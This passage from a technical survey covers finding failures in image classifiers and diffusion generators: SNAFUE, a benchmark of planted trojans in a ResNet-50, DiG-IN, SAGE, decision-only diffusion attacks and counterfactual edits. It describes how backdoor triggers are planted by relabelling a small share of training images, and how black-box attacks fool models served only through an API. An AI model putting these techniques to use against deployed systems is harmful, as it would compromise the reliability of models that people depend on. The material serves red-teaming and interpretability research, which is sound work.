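A person had to see a traffic light in the coloured circles. SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) automates that step. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, describe the procedure:

1. Make ten synthetic patches for a chosen pair of labels, such as "bee" to "fly".
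2. Run the patches and about 265,000 natural images through the target model, and take the embedding of each.
3. Give more weight to the patches that fooled the model most, and less to embedding values that vary widely among the patches.
4. Take the 300 natural images most similar to any of the patches, leaving out those for which the model already ranks the target label in its top ten.
5. Paste each one into 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target label most.

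The weight for an embedding value with mean μ and standard deviation σ across the patches is

w = max(0, 1 − σ/μ).

A value with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and one whose standard deviation equals its mean gets a weight of 0. The procedure helps testers by using the shared blind spots of embeddings. If the model represents a natural image and an error-causing patch alike, the natural image may cause the same error.

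On a ResNet-18, SNAFUE found that adding a cat can make the model label a photocopier "printer", adding a young child can make it label a tandem bicycle "tricycle", and black and white birds push it towards "killer whale". It found working natural patches for all nine ImageNet examples that earlier researchers had devised by hand. A larger run covered 5,000 pairs of easily confused labels and returned 50,000 natural patches, of which 6.9% caused the intended error in at least half the photographs they were pasted into. Patches cut from pictures of the target label did so 10.4% of the time, so SNAFUE's patches were less effective than adding the target object. They are more informative, though, because a cat should not affect whether the model labels a photocopier "printer". Unrelated labels were much harder to confuse, and only one of 1,000 patches reliably made the model label an item of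 clothing as a vehicle, street sign or traffic light.

SNAFUE can find only what its collection of images contains, and it can miss some of that. When the researchers added four known triggers to the collection, SNAFUE returned two of them. The ten images sometimes have nothing visible in common, or share so many features that any of them could be the cause. One set shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. The researchers also tried having one model caption the images and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children, but ChatGPT found no common theme for images that shared parallel lines, although people could see the lines.

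### Twelve planted faults

Researchers seldom know which faults a model has, so they cannot tell how many a tool missed. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by planting faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. They altered a small share of its training images so that the model learned to give a wrong label whenever a trigger appeared. Patch triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph. Style triggers redraw the whole photograph with the colours and textures of another picture. Natural triggers are objects already in the scene.

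| Kind | Trigger and resulting label | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star on a wallet: orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 92–98% |
| Style | jaguar: vizsla (a dog); elephant skin: ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank: ruler; wood grain on a ladle: capuchin | 82–100% |
| Natural | fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: cellphone; donut: spoonbill | 31–43% |

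Altering one image in 3,000 was enough to plant the patch and style triggers. For each natural trigger, the researchers relabelled about one image in 1,500. The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affect the label. Even with the trigger in the picture, only one tool consistently located it better than a simple edge detector did. The main test was harder, because the tools had to reconstruct triggers they had never been shown. It compared nine tools:

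- TABOR, an existing trojan detector
- four versions of feature visualisation, which drew either the label's neuron or ten neurons inside the network, using either Fourier waves or a small network that computes each pixel's colour
- ordinary adversarial patches
- robust feature-level adversaries, in the 2021 version and in a new one that retrains the generator to produce many patches
- SNAFUE

Each tool made 100 images per trigger and kept the ten that best met its objective. A thousand people then judged the results in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For every trigger, they chose from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

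No single tool helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. Of the single tools, both kinds of feature-level adversary, SNAFUE, and visualisations of the label's neuron drawn by a small network had the best averages. TABOR and the Fourier visualisations showed no convincing success, and no tool worked for the style triggers. Visualising neurons inside the network was less useful than visualising the label's neuron, probably because the model recognises a trigger through many neurons at once. Showing all nine tools' images together gave the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

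Guessing makes the scores look better than they are. A later paper gives the best tool's score as 49%. If a share k of answers came from recognising the trigger and the rest were random guesses, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, so k ≈ 0.42.

Guesses may not be random either. Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR's images, which are essentially noise, sometimes happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

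### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the 49%. A team led by Yun set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the feature-level adversaries that retrain a generator. Entrants could also try to identify four secret natural triggers by any method.

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
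|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Prototype Generation visualises features by optimising pixels, with light smoothing and a reward for variety. FEUD optimises a patch, describes it using CLIP, then redraws it with a diffusion generator to fit the description.

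TextCAVs searches with words. A language model lists words related to each ImageNet label, and a trained converter turns each word's CLIP embedding into a direction in the target model's activations. The method then measures how strongly each direction affects a label's score. It found all four triggers without generating images, and RFLA-Gen2, which does generate them, also found all four.

Both methods compared the faulty model with a clean one. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more they affected the faulty model, which removes the ordinary associations that every ImageNet classifier learns. A developer looking for faults that arose in normal training usually has no clean model to compare against. Prototype Generation, which does not use a clean model, still found three of the four faults.

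The competition's entries, too, failed on the style triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on planted faults, cites both the benchmark and the competition.

### Nameable triggers and missed textures

Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would easily recognise, so the benchmark measures how well tools recover faults that already have names. That suits a word-led method, since a language model can readily list a word like "carrot". The results are weak evidence of how well tools would find an unnameable failure like the one with mottled backgrounds. The planted faults are also unusually strong. Images with a smiley emoji are classified as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, whereas images of a fly on a flower are classified as "bee" less than 1% of the time.

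With little change, this multiple-choice format could test failures that people can't name. For patch and style triggers, the eight options were pictures, so participants never had to name anything. Researchers could plant a texture that has no name and ask people to pick it out from seven similar ones.

The failure on style triggers is more surprising, because a visual search might be expected to find textures. Part of the reason may be that most of the better tools make small patches, while a style changes the whole photograph. However, the feature visualisations filled the whole image, as did TABOR after the researchers adjusted it for styles, and both still failed. The style triggers worked far more often than the natural ones, so weak faults do not explain the failure. A lack of words does not explain it either, since people have words for wood grain and elephant skin.

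The survey cannot show whether a search missed the texture or found it in a form people could not recognise. Running the finished images through a clean copy of the model would help distinguish the two. An image that both models label "ice cream" probably shows ordinary features of ice cream, while one that only the faulty model labels that way probably contains some of the trigger.

A simpler search might also do better on styles than the tools, which tried to build the texture from nothing. A tester could redraw 50 photographs in the style of each of 1,000 texture pictures and count the labels that change. That takes 50,000 predictions, a small job for a classifier. A style that changes nearly every label to "ice cream" would stand out, provided the collection included something close enough to elephant skin.

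## Searching the inputs of an image generator

A search on pixels can change any colour value, and most of the changes that make a model fail look like noise or odd textures. Searching the inputs of an image generator instead limits the search to images the generator can produce. The gradient then runs from the target model's output back to the pixels, and through the generator to the latent and the conditioning vector.

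### Why the images look more natural

Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of this work, removes noise from a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. A decoder then turns the finished grid into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 colour values. Small changes to the grid can therefore alter an image in only about 2% as many independent ways as small changes to its pixels can.

The decoder alone does not make the changes look natural. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encoded photographs as grids and changed the grids directly, with no noise removal. The changes were smooth instead of grainy, and had an average success rate of 89% at fooling eight classifiers that the search had not used. When eight people judged single images as original or modified, they called 19.0% of the images from Latent Transfer Attack original, compared with 91.5% of unaltered photographs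 and 57.0% of images from DiffAttack, an older method that runs part of the noise removal. DiffAttack's images may have looked more natural partly because it was a weaker attack, since it fooled other classifiers much less often.

Noise removal helps because the network has learned to turn noisy pictures into natural ones, so it tends to remove faint patterns. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) point out in *DiG-IN* that other researchers use diffusion models to clean adversarial images for this reason. Any change that survives has to be one the network would generate, such as a different material or background. As a further precaution, Augustin and colleagues run the target model on 16 random crops of each image, with a little noise added, and average the loss over them. This is similar to the random shifts used in feature visualisation.

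### How DiG-IN works

DiG-IN searches the inputs of Stable Diffusion for an image that scores well on any objective with a gradient. To find errors involving the label "steel arch bridge", it works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent, and encode the prompt "a photograph of a steel arch bridge" as a conditioning vector C. Encode an empty prompt as a second vector N, the null-text vector.
2. Remove noise in 25 steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with C and once with N, and the sampler exaggerates the difference.
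3. Decode the result and compute the loss from the target model's output.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss back through all 25 steps.
5. Adjust the starting latent, the conditioning vectors and the null-text vectors, then repeat from step 2, for 15 rounds in total. Each denoising step has its own copies of C and N, which can drift apart.

The exaggerated noise prediction in step 2 is

e = ε(z, C) + 3 · (ε(z, C) − ε(z, N)),

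where z is the current grid and ε is the network's prediction. The sampler uses e to estimate the finished grid and then puts back a smaller amount of the same noise:

ẑ = (z − √(1 − a) · e) / √a,

next z = √a′ · ẑ + √(1 − a′) · e.

Here a and a′ set how much of the grid is picture at this step and the next, and they approach 1 as the noise disappears. Unlike some samplers, this one adds no fresh random noise at each step, so the same inputs always give the same image and the loss has a well-defined gradient.

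Storing every intermediate result from 25 steps would take more memory than a graphics card has. DiG-IN therefore uses checkpointing, which keeps a few results and recomputes the others during the gradient calculation. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient.

In practice, DiG-IN mostly searches the conditioning and null-text vectors and leaves the latent nearly as it was drawn, because the step size is 0.025 for the vectors and only 0.00025 for the latent. The optimiser changes each number by roughly one step size per round. Over 15 rounds, a value in the vectors can move by almost 0.4, while a value in the latent, whose typical size is 1, moves by at most about 0.004.

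Those vectors give the search plenty of freedom. In the version of Stable Diffusion that DiG-IN uses, each has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, so 25 of each kind come to about 3 million, nearly four times the number of colour values in the image. The images therefore look natural because of what the generator does with these numbers, not because the search has few of them to adjust.

After the first round, the vectors no longer match any sentence. The search might therefore separate details that the text encoder does not clearly distinguish, such as which of a fly's wings lies on top, as long as the generator can produce both versions.

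### CLIP's errors on compound names

CLIP can classify a photograph without any training on the labels, by comparing the photograph's embedding with the embedding of each label's name. Augustin and colleagues looked for images that CLIP gives a label y and an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a ConvNeXt, does not. They maximised

p_CLIP(y | x) − p_ConvNeXt(y | x).

They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for real pictures that showed the same thing.

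| Label from CLIP | What the optimised image showed | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| steel arch bridge | a stone arch bridge | many had the same error |
| wooden spoon | a spoon on a wooden table | many had the same error |
| waffle iron | a waffle | weaker, because the ConvNeXt also labelled some waffles "waffle iron" |
| space bar | the words "space bar" against outer space | few images fitted the pattern |

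CLIP seems to respond to part of a name, or to its words in the wrong combination. Replacing the ConvNeXt with another ImageNet classifier led to the same errors, which suggests that they come from CLIP rather than from the choice of classifier it was compared with.

The web images show that the errors occur in real pictures, but they don't reliably show how often. Augustin and colleagues found the images with a tool that ranks pictures by CLIP embedding. A picture that CLIP places close to "an image of an arch bridge" is probably also close to "steel arch bridge", so the tool may favour pictures that CLIP gets wrong.

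ImageNet's own photographs avoid this problem. Stone arch bridges belong under the label "viaduct", and CLIP labelled 7 of the 50 viaduct photographs in the validation set "steel arch bridge". That is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26%. Even 7% would be a serious error rate for one specific confusion.

Augustin and colleagues set out to find groups of failures that have no dataset and no text description. The errors they report do have short descriptions, and the researchers checked them by typing those descriptions into a search engine. In the terms used earlier, the failures were unproposed rather than unnameable. Someone who knew that CLIP compares pictures with names might even have guessed that a spoon on a wooden table would cause trouble, but the search was useful because it didn't require anyone to guess. These examples also can't show how often DiG-IN finds unnameable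 failures, since researchers naturally choose examples they can explain in a caption.

The results for other pairs of models are harder to sum up. A ConvNeXt labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while a vision transformer labelled them "red wine". Neither label is right, because ImageNet has no label for an empty wine glass. The ConvNeXt recognised only colourful shower curtains and the transformer only grey ones. A third search looked for images that favoured a classifier trained on adversarial examples over a standard one. It turned objects into smooth, cartoon-like versions with the same shape, which agrees with earlier evidence that such training makes classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture.

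### Edited photographs and images for neurons

DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph and change its label. It first finds a latent and null-text vectors that reproduce the photograph, then replaces the object's name in the caption with the new label. The optimiser raises the target model's confidence in that label and penalises changes outside the object.

Thirty people compared these edits with those of DVCE, an earlier method, on 30 randomly chosen examples. They preferred DiG-IN's edit in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in the other 22.5%. They called 76.0% of DiG-IN's edits realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. The study left out examples in which either method failed to reach 80% confidence in the new label, so it does not measure how often the methods succeed. It also did not test whether the edits help people find or understand failures.

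One set of edits does help explain an error. Augustin and colleagues took images of stone bridges that CLIP had labelled "steel arch bridge" and edited them until CLIP labelled them "viaduct". The changes suggest that CLIP separates the two labels by the shape of the arch, whereas a person would look at the material. They also tried to correct the errors of EVA02, a classifier with 90.05% accuracy on ImageNet. Most of the photographs they looked at either showed several objects or had the wrong label in the dataset, so the classifier was often not at fault.

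DiG-IN needs a starting prompt to make an image for a neuron. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then generates eight images of each object, and the search starts from the object whose images activate the neuron most on average. For several neurons in one network, that object was "water". Images from the prompt "water" activated these neurons only weakly, but the optimised images activated them more than any training photograph did. Each neuron responded to its own type of water and hardly at all to the images optimised for the other neurons. A person can see the differences between these types, but the vision-language model gave the same word for all of them.

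The same method can start from a photograph and hold the object fixed to show which backgrounds a neuron responds to. Raising the activation of one neuron linked to the label "fiddler crab" added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. In another test, the search strengthened a direction linked to "great white shark" in pictures of a fireboat and an alligator. The surface of the water changed and the classifier labeled the pictures "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still plainly visible. A developer could then test other objects in the same kind of water.

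### Failures that depend on the latent

DiG-IN uses the generator to test another model. When the generator is itself the model under test, a failure can depend on the latent alone, in which case no prompt describes it. SAGE, the system Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, keeps a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" fixed and searches for latents that produce a bad picture.

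SAGE adds a change d to a random latent, with every value of d between −1 and 1, and adjusts it to make several classifiers less confident that the picture shows a cat. Over many denoising steps, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the latent. SAGE therefore adds a shortcut during the search, mixing d into the grid at a later step:

z* = 0.9 · z + 0.1 · d.

The final image is made without the shortcut.

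The optimiser can also exploit the classifiers by producing a good image of a cat that they fail to recognise. Liu and colleagues made this harder by adding a classifier that sees only the outlines of objects. In a test of 40 runs, this raised the share of candidate failures that people confirmed from 32.5% to 77.5%. In the main experiment, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed 80.7% of candidates, compared with 12.5% for an ordinary gradient search.

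Some of the latents produced badly distorted pictures. Liu and colleagues started from each one and widened the range allowed for every value until the pictures improved or the latent stopped looking like a random draw. Latents sampled within these ranges produced similar distortions, so the failures form connected regions. Latents from these regions also produced distorted pictures with other prompts.

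The result can be described as "a distorted cat", but describing the cause would require a range for each of thousands of numbers, and rewording the prompt would not isolate it. This is the clearest example in this section of a failure whose cause has no verbal description, although the model fails at generating images rather than recognising them.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary use can reach these regions because their probability is greater than zero. With so many numbers, that says very little. Suppose a region limits each of 16,384 values to a range that a random draw hits 99.9% of the time. The chance that all the values fall inside is

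0.999^16,384 ≈ 0.00000008,

or about one in 13 million. Their other observation is more persuasive: they also saw distorted pictures among random samples.

SAGE found a second kind of failure, a natural-looking background with the object missing. For five fragile categories, including umbrellas and unicycles, the object was missing from 2.7% of randomly sampled pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from version 1.5 and 50.5% from the older generator GLIDE. A tester can find failures this common without an optimiser by generating a hundred pictures per prompt. They also matter when the generator is used to test a classifier. The error on flies on flowers affected only 0.72% of images, so a generator that omitted the fly 2.7% of the time would produce more false failures than real ones.

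When Liu and colleagues gave the search a target label, it also found distorted pictures that people could not interpret but two classifiers labelled with high confidence. One picture, found with the target label "Dalmatian", was a white texture with black spots. Using a generator therefore makes nonsense images less likely but does not rule them out.

### Checking that a latent is plausible

A generator is designed for latents whose values look like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimiser can move the latent far from anything random sampling would produce, and a bad picture from such a latent is weak evidence of how the generator behaves in normal use.

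The simplest check is the latent's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For n random values, the length is typically close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 1/√2. For a latent of 4 by 64 by 64,

typical length = √16,384 = 128, with a spread of about 0.7.

A length of 140 is therefore (140 − 128) / 0.7 ≈ 17 standard deviations too long, which will never happen by chance. It takes surprisingly little to get there. Adding an independent random change with a standard deviation of 0.44 to every value gives a length of about

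128 × √(1 + 0.44²) ≈ 140.

SAGE allows each value in a latent to change by up to 1, so the latent's length needs to be checked. DiG-IN's latents pass this check easily because each value changes by at most 0.004, which alters the length by no more than about 0.5.

A latent can also be too short. If every value is 0, each one is at the peak of the bell curve, but the latent's length is 0, and no random draw would look like that.

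Checking length alone isn't enough either, because a latent that alternates between 1 and −1 has a length of exactly 128. Liu and colleagues catch such cases with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how well the values fit a bell curve, and with limits on the mean and variance. By these tests, 12.7% of SAGE's successful latents for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were outliers, compared with 75.0% for ordinary gradient search. The Shapiro-Wilk cut-off they chose rejects about 5% of random draws, so SAGE's figure is not much above the rate expected for harmless latents.

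All these tests ignore the order of the values. An ordinary latent with its values sorted from lowest to highest would still pass, although neighbouring values would be almost identical. Measuring the correlation between neighbours would detect the sorting, because in a random latent of this size that correlation is nearly always within about 0.02 of zero.

No comparable test exists for conditioning vectors, which follow no known distribution. Similarity to the original prompt is an unreliable substitute. Liu and colleagues found a single word embedding that, when added to "A photo of a cat", made the generator draw a car every time. The altered prompt still had a higher CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). For DiG-IN, a more useful check is to keep the optimised vectors and draw new latents. If most of the new images cause the same error, the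 failure does not depend on one particular latent, and the tester has a set of examples to compare.

### Searches that see only the model's answers

DiG-IN and SAGE need gradients from the model that scores the images. Several methods from 2026 need only its outputs, so they also work on models available only through an API. They start from a photograph and look for a natural-looking change that makes the classifier misclassify the image.

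Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use the probabilities that the target model returns. They add noise to a photograph, then remove it over five steps and nudge the grid after each one. To choose a direction, one version of their method tries small random changes u and averages

[(S(z + ηu) − S(z)) / η] · u,

where S is the log-probability of the leading wrong label and η is a small number. Changes that raise S pull the average towards them, so it approximates the gradient. With up to 120 queries at the start and after each of the five steps, or 720 in all, this lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The best method that relied on other models' gradients left it at 17.7%.

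Chen and colleagues also tried small changes to the prompt's embedding. A ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.9% with these changes alone, 20.8% with changes to the grid alone, and 13.9% with both. DiG-IN gets most of its effect from the vectors, but it lets them move much more freely, whereas Chen and colleagues keep the embedding close to the original prompt.

For systems that return only a decision, such as "accept" or "reject", Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, add random noise to a photograph and use one pass of the diffusion model to estimate the cleaned-up picture. If the target model's decision changes, they adjust the noise to bring the picture closer to the original, then run the full noise removal. The full removal can undo the error, so they check the decision again and, if necessary, repeat with less noise. If no noise pattern changes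 the decision, they use more noise.

The method takes about 1,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 96.8% of photographs for a ResNet-50, and the same images fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average. Two decision-only pixel searches did nearly as well on the ResNet-50, but their images fooled the other classifiers only 7% to 8% of the time, so these searches probably relied more on quirks of the ResNet-50.

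Success depended heavily on how much noise the search could add:

| Maximum noise strength (0 to 1) | Success without refinement |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 75.4% |
| 0.6 | 97.3% |

More noise also erases more of the photograph, and Wang and Cullina warn that it can change the content. Like Chen and colleagues, they measured realism with automatic scores, which don't show whether a picture of a fly still shows a fly. A useful control would be to add and remove the same amount of noise without searching, and count how many labels change. People would also need to check a sample of the successes, as Maryam and colleagues did for their generated teddy bears.

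Images on the border between two labels can change label when they are saved. Chen and colleagues tested Latent-HSJA, an older decision-only method that moves along that border towards the original photograph. The ResNet-50 classified 37.9% of the method's images correctly after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. Many of the images had returned to their original label when saved as ordinary files, because saving rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. A tester should therefore always run the saved file through the model again.

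Researchers disagree about where in the generation process to intervene. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, argue that methods that change only the starting latent or rely on prompts drift away from natural images as generation proceeds. Their attack uses the intermediate steps instead, and they report that its images transfer 10% to 20% better to ordinary classifiers. The length check from the previous section doesn't apply to intermediate steps, because a half-finished grid is partly picture rather than pure noise.

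### What the generator and the starting prompt leave out

A search through a generator can't find failures on images that the generator can't produce. Stable Diffusion is known to render hands and feet badly, and DiG-IN's images have the same flaw. In one test, the researchers tried to turn a photograph into one of a Clumber, a breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion did not associate the name with a dog and produced a person, and the optimiser never recovered the dog. A model used for unusual images, such as X-rays or pictures from a factory camera, may fail on inputs that a general-purpose generator can't produce.

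The starting prompt also limits what the search finds. DiG-IN makes only 15 adjustments, each in the direction that improves the objective most at that point. To get from "a photograph of a fly" to a fly on a printed barcode, it would need a series of small changes that each make "bee" more likely. If faint stripes have no effect and only a complete barcode causes the error, the gradient does not point toward the barcode. Starting again from other random latents helps a little, and other prompts help more, but someone must again guess which prompts to try.

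Computing a gradient takes roughly twice as long as generating the image, and checkpointing adds another pass through the generator, so one round of the search takes about as long as generating four ordinary images. Fifteen rounds take as long as generating 60. If an error affects 1% of images from the plain prompt, 60 ordinary images have a 45% chance of including at least one example, and they are easier to interpret because nobody has optimised them. If the error affects one image in 10,000, the chance is only 0.6%, and a directed search is much more attractive.

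## Small edits that change the model's answer

A tester who has a photograph that the model gets wrong can look for a counterfactual edit, the smallest realistic change that would alter the answer. If a classifier labels a fly on a flower "bee", and fading out the petals changes the answer to "fly", the petals are a likely cause of the error. Testers can also edit photographs that the model gets right, which may reveal that the right answer depends on the background.

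### Three demands and one objective

A counterfactual edit has to change the model's answer, leave the image realistic and alter as little as possible. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, combine the demands for a new answer and a small change in one sum. For an original image x, an edited image x′ and a desired label y′, the search should

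minimise λ · L(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x),

where L measures how far the model f is from answering y′, D is the distance between the two images, and λ sets how much a new answer is worth. Suppose L is 4 for the original photograph, and some edit at a distance of 1.5 lowers it to 0.2. With λ = 0.2, leaving the photograph alone costs 0.8 and editing it costs 1.54, so the search makes no edit. With λ = 1, the costs are 4 and 1.7, and the edit wins. Realism has no term in this sum. Most methods obtain it by passing every candidate through an image generator.

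Without the demand for realism, an adversarial pattern is an excellent solution, but a viewer who compares the two versions learns nothing about petals.

The usual measures of realism do not detect edits that change a model's answer without explaining it. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared BTTF, an editing method for video classifiers, with an ordinary gradient attack on a classifier of facial emotions. The attack changed the classifier's answer on every video, and BTTF did so on 99%. The attack's edits explain nothing, but they also scored better on FID, which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from a reference set. The attack scored 0.68 and BTTF 19.03, where lower is better, because the attack hardly changes the frames.

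Making an edit as small as possible can also make it harder to understand. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the example of a face that a classifier places on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes, but a clear change to the mouth alone is more useful. They prefer edits that change few features to edits that minimise the total change.

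### Steering a diffusion model with the target's gradient

DiME, from 2022, was the first method to make such edits with a diffusion model. It adds enough noise to a photograph to hide the details but not the layout, then removes the noise in small steps while pushing the image towards the new label. The target classifier was trained on clean images, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. So before each step, DiME fully denoises a copy of the image without any push and computes the loss on that copy.

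It then has to carry the gradient back to the noisy picture. That picture is

z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a approaches 1 as the noise disappears. If the noise stays fixed, a small change in z corresponds to a change in x that is 1/√a times as large, so DiME simply divides the gradient by √a. Its loss adds up the classification error, a perceptual difference from the original and a pixel difference. If the answer doesn't change, DiME tries again with more weight on the classification error.

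These extra runs are expensive. DiME starts 60 steps from the end, so it needs 60 steps for the first clean image, 59 for the next, and so on:

60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 steps for one edit.

DVCE, from the same year, makes its edit in one run. It addresses a different weakness. An ordinary classifier's gradient is noisy and can still lead a diffusion model to adversarial patterns. DVCE adds a second classifier, trained to resist such patterns, whose gradient tends to point towards visible changes. It aligns the two gradients by projecting one onto a cone around the other, which is the set of all directions within a fixed angle of it.

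*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) removed DiME's extra runs by estimating the clean image in a single step. In attempts to add or remove smiles, this shortcut alone changed only 55.2% of answers, compared with 97.2% for DiME, and FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76. Making the gradient eight times as strong changed every answer but left visible artefacts, with an FID of 15.94.

MaskDiME solved this with two masks. At each step, it ranks the pixels by the size of the classification gradient and lets only the top 5%, plus a small margin, change. It resets the other pixels to the original photograph with a matching amount of noise. A second, smaller mask limits changes to the estimate of the clean image. FID fell to 0.71, every edit still changed the model's answer, and the method ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

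The differences are largest on ImageNet, where an edit may have to change a whole animal. The table gives the share of photographs on which each method changed the model's answer. The figures for DiME and DVCE come from an earlier comparison that Guo and colleagues cite.

| Method | Sorrel horse and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
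| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CLEAR | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

MaskDiME still edits the image while the noise level falls. Early edits can be large but spread across the image, while later ones stay local but may be too weak. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off by holding the noise at one intermediate level and making up to 15 corrections there. A generator predicts the clean image in one step for the classifier to label, and the search stops once the new label reaches a probability of 85%.

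FiRe was about three times as fast as MaskDiME and needed an eighth of the computation. The timings exclude training a new generator for each dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. On one set of faces, FiRe's smile edits changed an average of 1.71 other attributes, such as age or makeup, compared with 2.78 for MaskDiME. FiRe also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays, changing the classifier's answer every time.

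CLEAR edits the compressed grid of a generator instead of the pixels. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, noticed that the classifier's push u often opposes the direction v in which the generator is moving the picture. When it does, they split u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and weaken only the part along v:

û = u⊥ + (1 − β) · u∥, with β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1.

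If v = (1, 0) and u = (−7, 24), then u has length 25, its cosine with v is −0.28, and β is 0.56. CLEAR keeps the 24 and shrinks the −7, the part of u that opposes v, by 56% to about −3.1. In the reported tests, CLEAR retained 83% to 89% of the opposing part. Keeping all of it raised the number of other attributes changed from 1.30 to 2.16, and removing all of it lowered the share of answers that changed from 99.6% to 95.6%.

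Decoding a compressed grid slightly alters the whole picture, so as a last step CLEAR copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. It ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

Oueslati and colleagues' C-VCE adds a layer inside the generator in which each number stands for a named attribute, such as "Smiling" or "Young". When a person switches an attribute on or off, the generator redraws the face. C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less on average than a version of DVCE that works on compressed grids. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of the DVCE version's. C-VCE changed the classifier's answer slightly less often, on 97.9% of faces compared with 99.8% for the DVCE version.

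One group at the Technical University of Denmark developed MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR and also ran the speed comparisons. The speed gains are large enough to matter to anyone who wants thousands of edits. The quality scores are computed automatically and don't show whether the edits help a person find a fault in the model.

### Whose features does the edit show?

If an edit towards "bee" adds stripes to an insect, the target model may rely on stripes, or the generator may simply draw bees with stripes. Wang and colleagues raise this objection against DVCE, whose edits depend on a second classifier as well as on the target, and against DiG-IN, which writes the new label's name into the generator's prompt.

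DiME, MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR avoid both problems because their generators receive no label and only the target model directs the edits. BTTF gives its video generator the same neutral prompt whatever the new label is. C-VCE handles them least well, because a classifier's gradient helps determine where it edits the image, but the attribute settings determine what the edit is. Its edits therefore mostly show what the generator associates with an attribute such as "Smiling".

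The generator still influences the edit after the label is removed. A generator trained on faces has learned that certain features occur together, so pushing towards one may bring in the others. Masks limit where this can happen, but a mask can be in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that CLEAR perfectly preserves everything outside the edited region because it copies those pixels, and that this does not show the region was right. A tester could run the same search on a second classifier that lacks the suspected fault. If both searches produce the same edit, that edit is probably not evidence about the target.

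In an example from BTTF, the target is the likely source. Wang and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of 60 human actions and asked for edits that would produce the answer "kicking". The people in the edited videos all stepped backwards, and none of them kicked. Many of the "kicking" clips in the training data turned out to show two people, one kicking and the other moving back to dodge, so the classifier had apparently learned the dodge. This fault is easy to describe once seen, but nobody had proposed it beforehand. The next step would be to collect ordinary videos of people stepping back and count how many the classifier labels "kicking".

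A method designed to produce sensible edits could have hidden that fault. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an extra classifier on features that merely accompany a label, then penalises any edit that changes them. It does this to produce edits that make sense in the real world, even though the model being explained may rely on those features. Someone searching for failures wants to see such features change if the model relies on them. For the same reason, an edit that changes few other attributes isn't always better. If a smile classifier relies on makeup, a faithful edit should change the makeup.

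### Does the edit work on a copy of the model?

Bender and colleagues propose that an explanation should be faithful to the model, understandable and sufficient to act on, three qualities they take from older work on explaining expert systems. To test faithfulness, they try each edit on a second copy of the model, trained to reproduce the original's answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested their fooling images in a similar way, but did not train their copy to match the original's answers.

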